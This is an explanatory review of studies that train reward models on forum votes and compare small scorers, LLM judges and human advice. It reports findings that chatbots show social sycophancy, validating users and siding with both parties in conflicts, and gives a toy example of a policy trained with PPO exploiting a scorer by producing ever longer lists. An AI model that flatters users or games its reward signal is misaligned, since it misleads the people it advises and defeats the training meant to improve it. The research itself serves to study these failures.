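Rosset and colleagues wanted answers to be useful, relevant, grounded in evidence, truthful and thorough. They turned these principles into six rules, called axioms, each of which produces pairs of answers with a known winner. The table applies the rules to the invented question about bread that won't rise, where the answers scored 40 (check the yeast), 30 (use less salt), 25 (put the dough somewhere warm) and 12 (buy a bread machine). The last column shows how often raters preferred the intended winner in samples of real pairs.

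| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Raters who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | "Check the yeast" | "Buy a bread machine" | 79% |
| Relevance | "Check the yeast" | An answer to a related question, such as how to soften a crust | 74% |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with search results | ChatGPT's answer, written without them | 57% |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer, written with search results | The same answer with false claims, such as "yeast needs boiling water" | 75% |
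| Groundedness (quality of evidence) | ChatGPT's answer, using passages about yeast | ChatGPT's answer, using only passages about the history of bread | 89% |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the yeast and salt answers | "Put the dough somewhere warm" | 80% |

For thoroughness, the raters faced a harder choice than the one in the table, because they compared the combined answer with the top-voted one.

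Rosset and colleagues dropped every type of pair in which raters chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. This removed the comparison between ChatGPT with and without search results, probably because ChatGPT already knew enough to answer most of the questions. The remaining groundedness pairs compared a search-based answer with a poor forum answer or an answer to a different question.

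The raters also made mistakes, preferring the sound answer to its corrupted version only 75% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. The false claims were meant to be believable, so a rater who doesn't look them up can easily miss them.

Training takes the size of the vote gap into account:

loss = max(0, m − (score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer))

The margin m between two forum answers is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. For the yeast and bread-machine answers, it is log₁₀(40/12), or 0.52. If the scorer gives them 0.9 and 0.6, the gap of 0.3 is 0.22 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.22. Once the answer with more votes scores at least 0.52 higher, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the model. Machine-written answers have no votes, so their pairs use a fixed margin of 0.25, which is the margin between two forum answers when one has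 1.8 times as many votes as the other.

### Agreement with people, compared with GPT-4

The human test used 500 open-ended questions, such as how biodiversity benefits society. The answers came from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna-13B, including versions that searched the web or had GPT-4 correct a draft. At least three raters compared each pair, and the majority choice became the label. The small scorer matched 66.8% of the labels, and GPT-4 matched 65.4%.

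It is safer to treat the small scorer and GPT-4 as equally aligned with people, although Rosset and colleagues conclude that their scorer is better aligned. Judging by the reported percentages, the test seems to have had somewhat more than 2,000 pairs, so the margin of error for the difference is about 2 points. GPT-4 also called 8.9% of the pairs ties, which presumably counted as misses. Half credit for these ties would raise its agreement with people to about 70%. The small scorer's two largest leads came in the matchups where GPT-4 declared the most ties.

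The raters ranked the six sources of answers in a consistent order, from GPT-4 at the top to plain Vicuna at the bottom. A rule that always picked the answer from the higher-ranked source, without reading either answer, would agree with about 71% of the labels. Neither scorer knew this order in advance, and matching GPT-4 with 220 million parameters would be impressive. But a scorer could reach 67% by recognizing the style of the stronger systems, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one by the same system.

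The scorer's agreement with raters rose as the researchers added more types of pairs:

| Training pairs | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Relevance added | 34.2% |
| Groundedness added | 56.5% |
| Truthfulness and quality of evidence added | 65.9% |
| Thoroughness added | 66.8% |

The scorer trained only on votes did worse than guessing on machine-written text. On average it ranked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, above all the other systems, and GPT-4 next to last. Rosset and colleagues blame differences in style, noise in the votes and the lack of irrelevant answers on the forum. The lack of irrelevant answers can't be the main cause, because adding off-topic answers made the agreement slightly worse.

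Groundedness pairs brought the largest gain, 22 points. But they were the first pairs to include machine-written answers, and the machine-written answer always won. The scorer may have learned to reward ChatGPT's style rather than its use of evidence. One could check this by training on the same pairs with ChatGPT answers written without search results. The gains also depend on the order in which the researchers added the principles, so they don't measure what each principle would contribute alone.

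Another reason for caution is the small scorer's performance on a separate dataset of 17,622 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The scorer agreed with human preferences on 58.1% of the pairs, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed on 56.7%.

### LitBench: stories instead of advice

Members of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts post prompts, write stories in response and vote on them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on those votes. Stories differ from advice in that readers don't have to act on them, but the study is relevant here because the researchers also tested a vote-trained scorer on new machine-written text, without adding constructed pairs to its training data.

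Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the preferred stories often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. One prompt asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the preferred response, a singer performs to thunderous applause and then pours the shampoo. In the rejected one, a fight between God and Satan turns out to have happened in an asylum.

LitBench kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and excluded very long ones. In each pair, the winner had to be the later story, as in the Stanford dataset, and the vote gap had to be at least a quarter of the winner's votes. The longer story won 65% of these pairs, so LitBench removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. The final dataset has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

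A Bradley-Terry scorer built on Llama with 8 billion parameters predicted 78% of the test votes. Scorers that generate the letter A or B, as SteamSHP does, were about as accurate, but training them to explain their choice first lowered their accuracy to 72%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and GPT-4.1 reached 70%. With 2,480 test pairs, the Bradley-Terry scorer's five-point lead over Claude is too large to be due to chance. An untrained Llama model of the same size reached only 58% as a judge, so most of the scorer's accuracy above chance came from training on the votes.

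The filters seem to have helped too. A one-billion-parameter scorer trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule leveled off at 65%. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without the length correction, reached 70% and usually picked the longer story. Both did worse than a scorer of the same size trained on the much smaller filtered set, though that scorer had an advantage because the test pairs had passed the same filters.

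### New stories and new raters

For the human test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The Llama scorer selected the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared them, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The peer-reviewed 2026 version of *LitBench* reports that the workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

That is low, given that each pair contained the scorer's highest- and lowest-ranked stories out of 64. The margin of error would be about 5 points if every judgment were independent. It is probably larger, because people who judge the same pair tend to agree and there were only 40 pairs. The true figure could be close to 50%. Raters may also have seen little difference in quality between two stories that similar models wrote for the same prompt, which would limit any scorer's agreement with them.

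The 2025 preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on this test. But the test used pairs to which the Llama scorer gave very different scores, and Claude may have rated them closer together. A fairer comparison would include pairs made from Claude's own best and worst choices.

Fein and colleagues also tested their best scorer on five outside benchmarks of writing quality, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. They point out that judging edits differs from comparing whole stories, but a developer who wanted to score a chatbot's writing would still learn more from these results than from the 78%.

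### Two ways to beat a larger judge

A scorer can beat a larger judge at predicting held-out votes, which are votes from its source community that were not in its training data. It can also agree more than the judge does with fresh raters, who took no part in the voting.

| Scorer | Test | Small scorer | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Held-out votes on human stories | 78% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
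| LitBench | Fresh raters, machine-written stories | 56% | About 50% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Axiomatic, votes only | Fresh raters, machine-written answers | 38% | 65% (GPT-4) |
| Axiomatic, all principles | Fresh raters, machine-written answers | 67% | 65% (GPT-4) |

Beating a judge on held-out votes is weaker evidence than beating it on fresh raters' preferences, because the scorer was trained on the community's votes and the judge was not. If r/WritingPrompts readers love a punchline, a scorer that has learned this will beat a judge that applies different but equally reasonable standards. Testing against fresh raters removes that advantage. They can still miss false claims, as the corrupted answers showed, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

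The axiomatic scorer's lead also depended on the test. Rosset and colleagues had it find the top-voted answer to a Stack Exchange question among the other answers and about 40 answers to related questions. They averaged one divided by the rank of the top-voted answer, so a perfect scorer would get 1. The small scorer got 0.65 and GPT-4 got 0.46, a much wider gap than in the human test. The small scorer had trained on the same kind of off-topic answer.

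The table also shows that votes alone do not explain the axiomatic result. The scorer trained only on votes ranked machine-written answers backwards, and the version that matched GPT-4 was also trained on thousands of ChatGPT answers.

### Newer judges

Newer scorers still do worse than LitBench's own on the LitBench test. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open reward models on LitBench and got scores between 57% and 70%. They also trained models of 4 and 12 billion parameters on a mixture that included LitBench's training pairs, and the best reached just under 70%. Training on one forum's votes still seems to be the best way to predict that forum's votes.

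Reward models and prompted judges both do worse when tested against professional raters. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, on which reward models averaged 58.2% and prompted judges 53.9%. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 trained evaluators scored the benchmark's machine-written texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and the paired texts had similar lengths and no factual or grammatical errors. Without length or errors as clues, neither kind of scorer did much better than guessing on average.

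Small scorers don't always outperform larger judges. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a Bradley-Terry scorer agreed with expert judgments of stories 54.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge stories did best, at 68.3%.

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, report a larger win. Given four stories, their scorer, built on Qwen3-8B, picked the preferred one 75.0% of the time, against 66.3% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. But only about 6,000 of its 100,000 training pairs came from readership figures for human-written stories. A language model chose the winner in roughly half of the others, and four language models proposed most of the test labels, which people then checked. The scorer may therefore have partly learned what language models prefer. A Llama-based scorer trained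 on the same data reached only 61.4%, below GPT-4o, so the choice of base model mattered a great deal.

The general-purpose judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show whether a small scorer would still keep up with the strongest models of late 2026.

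## TuringAdvice and later studies: is top-voted advice still a good standard?

A forum's top-voted answer is an obvious standard for machine-written advice because readers have already chosen it over the others. AdvisorQA similarly ranks a machine's answer among four human answers. Language models rarely beat the top human answer in 2020, but by 2025 professional advisers ranked some models above it.

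### Fresh questions from Reddit

To pass the test in *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), a language model had to give advice at least as helpful as the best human advice. For each round of testing, the researchers collected 200 popular questions posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks, too recently to be in any model's training data. The questions came from forums about relationships, legal trouble, computer problems and life in general. The human advice for each question was its highest-scoring suitable comment, which needed a score of at least 20.

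The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to compare the machine's advice with advice written by people. They chose not to post the machine's advice on Reddit and count the votes, because the people asking had real problems and might do something harmful on the advice of a machine they took for a person.

Three workers read each question with both answers, without knowing which one a model had written. Each worker chose the more helpful answer, then rated the other as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. If they rated it slightly helpful, they marked whether its main problem was the meaning or the writing. Otherwise, they marked whether it might help in some other situation. The majority decided which answer won.

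The table shows how often each source of advice beat the top comment in the October and November 2020 round. A source as good as the top comment would score 50%.

| Source of advice | Preferred to the top comment |
|---|---|
| Second-highest comment | 41% |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 14.5% |
| Grover-Mega (1.5 billion parameters) | 4.5% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 4.0% |
| Top comment on the most similar old question | 4.0% |
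| Fixed templates, such as "get a lawyer" | 2.5% |

The researchers trained T5 to imitate about 600,000 pieces of forum advice. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 for further training, so they showed it each question laid out like a Reddit page, followed by the start of a comment with 533 points. GPT-3 did no better than copying advice written for someone else. Workers rated 10% of its answers dangerous, compared with 3% of T5's.

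Many of the failures were basic misunderstandings. A manager in New Jersey asked whether an employer could make staff eat in an unheated tent, and explained that the job required staying on the property for the whole shift. T5 generated a question about whether there was a reason the manager couldn't leave the property, though the post had already given one.

T5 had scored 9.0% in a February 2020 round. Zellers and colleagues suspect that looser screening of workers explains some of the rise. A worker who clicks at random picks the machine's advice half the time, which raises the score of any model that should score near zero.

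The top-voted comment is an imprecise standard. Workers preferred the second-highest comment to it 41% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A model has to be only slightly better than the runner-up to pass.

### Professionals prefer the models

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models on r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline. They collected four answers to each of 50 questions: the top comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of the thread's scores, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

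The 161 raters in the first study came from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants. They qualified by reporting that they worked in teaching, human resources, career coaching, or a job such as therapist, nutritionist or personal trainer. The paper calls them experts but concedes that they may not technically be. A teacher, for example, doesn't necessarily know much about changing an adult's habits. Each rater judged four answers to each of two questions without knowing where the answers came from. They rated six statements about each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked the four answers to each question by overall effectiveness and again by long-term benefit.

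Both models ranked above both human comments, and their lead grew when raters considered long-term benefit. Kumar and colleagues show the main averages in charts but give exact figures for a smaller check on 20 posts from November 2025, too recent for GPT-4o to have seen in training. Three of the researchers were its raters.

| Statement about the answer | 90th-percentile comment | Top comment | GPT-4o |
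|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.07 | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 3.70 | 4.62 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 4.37 | 5.03 | 6.57 |
| Tailored to the person | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Would seek advice from this source again | 3.80 | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| More focused on pleasing than on objective guidance | 3.28 | 3.45 | 5.03 |

On the first five statements, GPT-4o led the top comment by more than the top comment led the weaker one. When the three researchers ranked the answers, giving 3 points for first place and 1 for last, GPT-4o averaged 2.72, so it beat an average of 1.72 of the two human comments. Even if it always beat the weaker comment, it beat the top one in at least 72% of the rankings. T5's figure five years earlier was 14.5%, on other forums and with other raters.

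The 72% figure is less reliable than the main study's result because the three researchers knew what they were testing and could probably recognize a model's style. Both problems were smaller in the main study, and its result was in the same direction.

Length is a bigger concern. One question came from an unemployed 31-year-old man who had few friends but was physically fit and wanted to help people. The top comment suggested in one sentence that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o wrote five numbered steps with headings, from setting small goals to seeing a therapist, although its instructions had ruled out bullet points. Raters who are asked whether an answer is thorough will prefer GPT-4o's. The top comment's idea is arguably better, and GPT-4o mentions personal training only in passing.

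A second study, with 49 new raters and 25 of the questions, gives some support to that view. GPT-5 edited the top comments and GPT-4o's answers, with or without suggestions from the first group of raters. When it edited without suggestions, its versions of the human comments ranked best overall, and its versions of GPT-4o's answers ranked best for long-term benefit. So the ideas in human comments can compete when they are written out properly. But GPT-5 also added ideas of its own. For example, it gave the fitness comment a first step for that day, a cheap first-aid certificate, a plan for bad days and a crisis line.

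Kumar and colleagues also report that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. They conclude that progress on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce better advice. The rankings hardly support this conclusion. Raters ranked the two models about equally overall (p = 0.65), and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.08). GPT-5 ran on its low verbosity setting, so it may have lost points for writing less. Neither model is current, and comparing two models can't establish a trend.

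### Scoring answers above the training range

A reward model trained on community votes learns to rank human answers. A developer in 2026 wants it to rank machine answers, and if the raters are right, many of these are better than any human answer in the thread. Ranking each machine answer among the human ones then gives the same result for any two models that always come first, even if one writes much better advice.

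Comparing their raw scores on each question would separate the two models, but only if the scorer still works above the range of quality it learned from. A simple example shows how it can fail. Suppose that helpfulness depends only on the number of concrete suggestions in an answer. Each new suggestion adds less than the one before, and beyond seven the answer becomes too long to use. For n suggestions,

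helpfulness = 14n − n²

The human answers contain one to four suggestions, and from their votes the scorer has learned to give 10 points for each.

| Answer | Suggestions | Helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| Human B | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| Human C | 3 | 33 | 30 |
| Human D | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Machine A | 7 | 49 | 70 |
| Machine B | 8 | 48 | 80 |
| Machine C | 9 | 45 | 90 |

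The scorer correctly ranks all six pairs of human answers and all twelve pairs of a human and a machine answer, since every machine answer is better than every human one. But it gets all three pairs of machine answers wrong. Its overall accuracy is 18 out of 21, or 86%, so a developer who tested it on a mixture of pairs would probably be satisfied. PPO would then push the policy model toward ever longer lists. An answer with 14 suggestions would score 140 but have a helpfulness of zero.

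More votes on the same kind of answer wouldn't fix this. The gaps in helpfulness between the human answers shrink from 11 to 9 to 7, so a more flexible scorer could learn that each extra suggestion helps less than the one before. But it couldn't learn how many suggestions it takes before adding more does harm, because no human answer has more than four suggestions.

Real scorers don't have to fail this way, because they start from language models trained on far more than forum threads. Some of what they learn about good advice may carry over to advice better than the forum's. This didn't happen with the votes-only version of the axiomatic scorer, which did worse than guessing on machine-written answers, though the answers' unfamiliar style may have caused this as much as their unfamiliar quality.

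A developer could test a scorer for this problem by having people compare several machine answers to the same question, then measuring the scorer's accuracy on those pairs alone. Adding some of these comparisons to the training data would extend the scorer's range, but the developer would have to pay raters again.

### Do raters just like being agreeable?

Raters might have preferred the models for being warm and agreeable, which isn't the same as giving good advice. GPT-4o's rating for pleasing the person was 5.03, above the midpoint of the scale, so even people who ranked it first thought it leaned toward pleasing.

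Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured this tendency in 11 models, including GPT-5. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a term from sociology for the self-image that people want to keep up in front of others. A model can protect it by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. GPT-4o labeled answers to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, marking whether each answer showed a given behavior. A model's score is then

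sycophancy score = share of the model's answers with the behavior − share of human answers with it

| Behavior | Models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Hedges or avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 points |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that some of these requests came from AdvisorQA. The table therefore shows a second way in which machine answers differ from those a vote-trained scorer was trained on. Most chatbot answers validate feelings and hedge, but forum members seldom do either, so the votes contain limited evidence about how much of each is helpful.

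The differences don't prove that the models gave worse advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation can comfort people and that indirectness is polite in some cultures. Length may also inflate the figures, because a long answer has more room for a sympathetic sentence and the label doesn't record how much of the answer is sympathy.

Stronger evidence comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. One person had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park after finding no bins. The human reply said they were at fault because visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o said they weren't at fault and praised their intention to clean up. On 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models protected the poster's self-image 46 percentage points more often than human commenters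 did.

A model might have different standards from Reddit's. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the person asking, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each from the other party's point of view. If a model's standards are consistent, its verdicts should favor only one party. On average, the models' verdicts were that each party was not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. Some of these verdicts may be fair, since the other party's version can leave out the worst of what they did, but 48% seems too high for that to explain every case.

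Later work suggests that the problem varies with the type of model. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found less of this two-sided agreement in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. But the general tendency is well supported. A 2026 study in *Science* found that 39% of human responses endorsed the user's actions, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the rate was at least 38 percentage points higher for all eleven models in the study.

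A model that agrees less often doesn't necessarily have better judgment. In the 2025 version, Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the people Reddit had blamed, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. But Gemini also blamed 47% of the people Reddit had cleared, compared with only 5% for GPT-4o. Gemini was harsher with both groups, and its overall accuracy was slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether people reward sycophancy when they compare answers, using 1,404 requests for personal advice from three existing preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and hedging than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. The objection is therefore partly right. People do prefer a gentle style, or something that goes with it, but these data show no sign that they prefer answers that leave a mistaken premise unchallenged.

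Sycophancy probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. Kumar and colleagues' raters were reading someone else's problem, so the models weren't flattering them, and the models' lead grew when raters thought about the long term. People on r/getdisciplined also already believe they need to change. An agreeable answer can do more damage in a quarrel, where the person asking may want to hear that the other side is wrong. For such conflicts, blunt top-voted comments may still be a useful standard, although Cheng and colleagues warn that those comments reflect the views of Reddit's users and come from strangers who don't know the people involved.

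### What happened to people who followed the advice

Votes and ratings both measure how advice looks before anyone has tried it. If the person who slept through alarms reported a week later whether the loud clock worked, that would be better evidence than 68 votes from people who hadn't tried it.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people followed a chatbot's advice and whether it improved their well-being. Participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes for personal advice, while a control group talked to one about hobbies and interests. Everyone completed surveys of mood and well-being right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when the researchers also asked whether they had followed the advice. People readily followed it, but it did not improve their well-being.

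This finding is a warning that advice can persuade people without helping them. It isn't evidence that the advice was bad, because even good advice from one conversation may not change someone's well-being within three weeks. It also isn't evidence that the forum's top-voted human advice is better, because nobody in the comparison received it, and it might not have improved anyone's well-being either.

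The effects of financial advice are easier to measure. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated the rest of a person's life under realistic job and investment conditions, assuming the person followed the model's advice. MIT Sloan (2026), where one of the researchers works, describes the advice as generally sensible. Because the lives are simulated, the study can't show whether real people would keep following the advice. The method also requires a good model of what follows from each choice, which economists have for retirement savings but nobody has for questions such as how to deal with a friend who tells long stories.

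Forums hold some evidence about outcomes, because people sometimes return to Reddit to report what they did and how it went. Zellers and colleagues skipped these update posts when choosing test questions and tried to remove later updates from the questions they kept, which made sense for a test of new advice. Researchers could instead train a scorer on the updates to rate advice that worked above advice that failed. The data would be sparse and biased, because people with a dramatic ending are probably more likely to come back, and they can only report on the advice they chose to follow.

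## WorldPM: transfer from public forums to general preferences

Votes on advice are scarcer than votes on other subjects. AdvisorQA has 9,350 threads for training, while Stack Exchange can supply about 15 million preference pairs, most of them about programming and mathematics. A developer could try to improve a reward model for advice by training it first on the Stack Exchange votes and then on advice. This should work if voters on different subjects favor similar qualities in an answer.

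### Votes first, specific comparisons second

Askell and colleagues trained their scorers in this order in 2021 and called the first stage preference model pretraining. The public data included 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits and 1.1 million from Reddit. The Reddit pairs came from about 50 hand-picked forums, including LifeProTips and others on relationships, social skills and personal finance, so the mixture already contained a little of the advice that AdvisorQA later collected.

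For Stack Exchange, each answer's votes became a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative count scored −1. On this scale the four replies in the alarm thread, with 68, 10, 1 and 0 votes, would score 6, 3, 1 and 0. A reply with 60 votes would also score 6, so it and the reply with 68 could never form a pair. Because of the logarithm, the asker's approval counts about as much as doubling the votes. This gives one person a lot of weight, but the asker is the only reader who certainly has the problem.

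The obvious next step is to train on pairs of answers with different scores. Askell and colleagues got better results by discarding the order and keeping only a label. They split each pair into two judgments about single answers. Given the loud clock and "just get up", the scorer would learn that

- the clock answer marked GOOD ranks above the same answer marked BAD
- "just get up" marked BAD ranks above the same reply marked GOOD

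The scorer never compares the clock with "just get up" directly. It only learns which label fits each of them.

After this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the models on small sets of comparisons about summaries, common sense and ethics. Of the two ways of pretraining on votes, good/bad pretraining beat pretraining on ordinary pairs by an average of about 5 points of accuracy after 500 fine-tuning pairs, and by about 2 points after 5,000. Pretraining on votes also beat skipping it, but with 500 fine-tuning pairs it helped only models above roughly a billion parameters, and with 5,000 pairs it helped less.

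Askell and colleagues were surprised that the cruder good/bad labels worked better. They think a scorer trained on ordinary pairs learns a detailed ranking, and fine-tuning must then undo the parts that don't fit the new task, whereas good/bad labels leave less to undo. They tested this with an artificial task in which the "answers" were 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. They pretrained scorers on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. Scorers pretrained on versions with more swaps learned the original order more slowly, and beyond a certain number of swaps they learned more slowly than a scorer with no pretraining. A scorer that had only learned which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order.

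This shows that a wrong ranking can be worse than no ranking. It doesn't show that unlearning caused the 5-point difference on real text, because good/bad pretraining there also changes the scorer's input and doubles the number of pairs. Unlearning is still a plausible problem for advice, since a scorer that has learned exactly how mathematicians rank proofs may have to unlearn much of that before it can rank replies to someone who can't get out of bed.

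Scorers pretrained on preferences alone usually ended up worse after fine-tuning than scorers that had skipped this stage. They did better when they were also trained to predict the text of the preferred answer. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference task by itself teaches trivial features such as length and the frequency of certain words.

In another experiment, researchers replaced the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model and still labeled the human comment as preferred. Training on these pairs transferred better to tasks that included machine-written text. In 2021 it was fairly safe to assume that people wrote better comments than models. But by 2025 professional advisers ranked some models above the top human comment, so the same labels could now train a scorer to prefer the worse advice.

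### Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange

Four years later, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, applied the idea with more data and larger models. To choose a forum, the team first trained a separate scorer on 800,000 preference pairs from each of Quora, Reddit and Stack Exchange, starting each time from the same language model with 7 billion parameters. For each pair, they picked two answers to a post at random and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. On Stack Exchange, the asker's acceptance counted as one extra vote, much less than in the 2021 formula.

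Wang and colleagues write that they kept the binary approach Askell and colleagues used in 2021. But they describe training on pairs of different answers, which Askell and colleagues called ranked data and found less effective. Wang and colleagues also describe no correction for when an answer was posted, so early answers keep whatever advantage they had.

None of the five benchmarks consists of forum answers. One uses votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' replies to their own questions. Another averages five tests with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix chat, reasoning or code, and safety. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, with the reward model ArmoRM for comparison.

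| Benchmark | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Checkable answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange data outperformed those trained on other forums on every benchmark. It also beat ArmoRM on two of them, although Stack Exchange users were not judging chatbot responses. The Reddit model did worst on Chatbot Arena, the benchmark that matters most for advice, where it agreed with 55.1% of people's choices, not far above chance.

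The team also tested each scorer on the other sources' preferences, and added a scorer trained on HelpSteer2, a small dataset from trained raters. Some sources are harder to predict than others, so the fair comparison is between scorers tested on the same source. The Stack Exchange scorer generalized best of the three forum scorers here too.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to quality, since Stack Exchange moderates strictly and removes replies with little substance. The result could also reflect format, since Stack Exchange answers and chatbot replies are both usually self-contained explanations, while a Reddit comment may be a one-line joke. They don't list the Reddit forums they used, and a scorer trained only on LifeProTips might have done better or worse than 55.1%.

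An experiment with Quora partly separates the effect of the text from that of the votes. The team used an existing reward model to filter the Quora pairs, dropping every pair where it disagreed with the voters. Training on the remaining pairs raised scores from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB and from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench, about level with Stack Exchange. This suggests that the problem with the Quora data was the votes rather than the text.

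Filtering does not make bad votes informative. If a forum's votes were coin flips, the filter would keep the half of the pairs in which the vote happened to agree with the reward model, and a scorer trained on that half would learn the reward model's preferences. Wang and colleagues found something close to this when they trained scorers on the discarded pairs. Those scorers agreed with only 37% to 38% of the Chatbot Arena choices, so reversing their predictions would have made them about as accurate as the scorers trained on the pairs that passed. The team reasonably decided not to filter, because filtering replaces the forum's preferences with another model's.

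The size of the vote gap hardly mattered. Scorers trained only on pairs one or two votes apart agreed with 63.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices, against 62.5% for those trained on gaps of eleven or more. Training on wider gaps raised RewardBench scores by about 5 points but lowered RM-Bench scores by about 4. The Stanford team, by contrast, had found that fewer pairs with clearer winners worked better for SteamSHP. Perhaps a one-vote lead means more on Stack Exchange than on Reddit, or hundreds of thousands of pairs are enough for the errors in close votes to cancel out.

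### Why mathematics alone was enough

Surprisingly, a scorer trained only on answers from the mathematics board agreed with people's choices between chatbots as often as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Scorers trained only on Stack Overflow, or only on the 170 or so smaller boards, came within half a point of the scorer trained on everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject, and that users of one forum community vote in consistent ways.

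WorldPM's evidence is equally consistent with the model having learned only qualities that people welcome on any subject, such as answering the question asked, finishing the explanation and not contradicting oneself. A model could learn these from mathematics without learning what people value in replies about a divorce. With an accuracy of 63% on Chatbot Arena, WorldPM could have missed many preferences.

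The votes may not be responsible for all of the transfer. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* describes reward models that learned from the beginnings and endings of web documents, without any human labels. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text produced steady gains on both versions of RewardBench, so mathematical text seems to teach a reward model something useful even without votes. To measure what the votes add, one could train a second scorer on the same mathematics answers, without using the votes, to tell an answer to the question from an answer to a different question. Any lead the vote-trained scorer had over this one would come from the voting.

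### Fifteen million pairs

WorldPM collected every usable pair from Stack Exchange, about 15 million, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass over the data. It tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on outside test sets as the training data grew, and sorted the tests into three groups.

| What the test asks | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the scorer spot a well-written answer that is off topic, incomplete or factually wrong? | Improves steadily | Improves steadily | Improves steadily |
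| Can it pick the correct answer in mathematics, code, science and similar subjects? | No improvement | Slight improvement on two of six tests, worse on some harder ones | Improves on all six |
| Does it agree with people or GPT-4 about which answer is better? | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The loss on flawed answers follows a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion. This should help anyone training a policy model with PPO, because a reward model trained on more votes should be less likely to give high scores to friendly, fluent, off-topic text. The AdvisorQA model that answered a question about phone use with tips on coffee shops and gratitude produced this kind of text.

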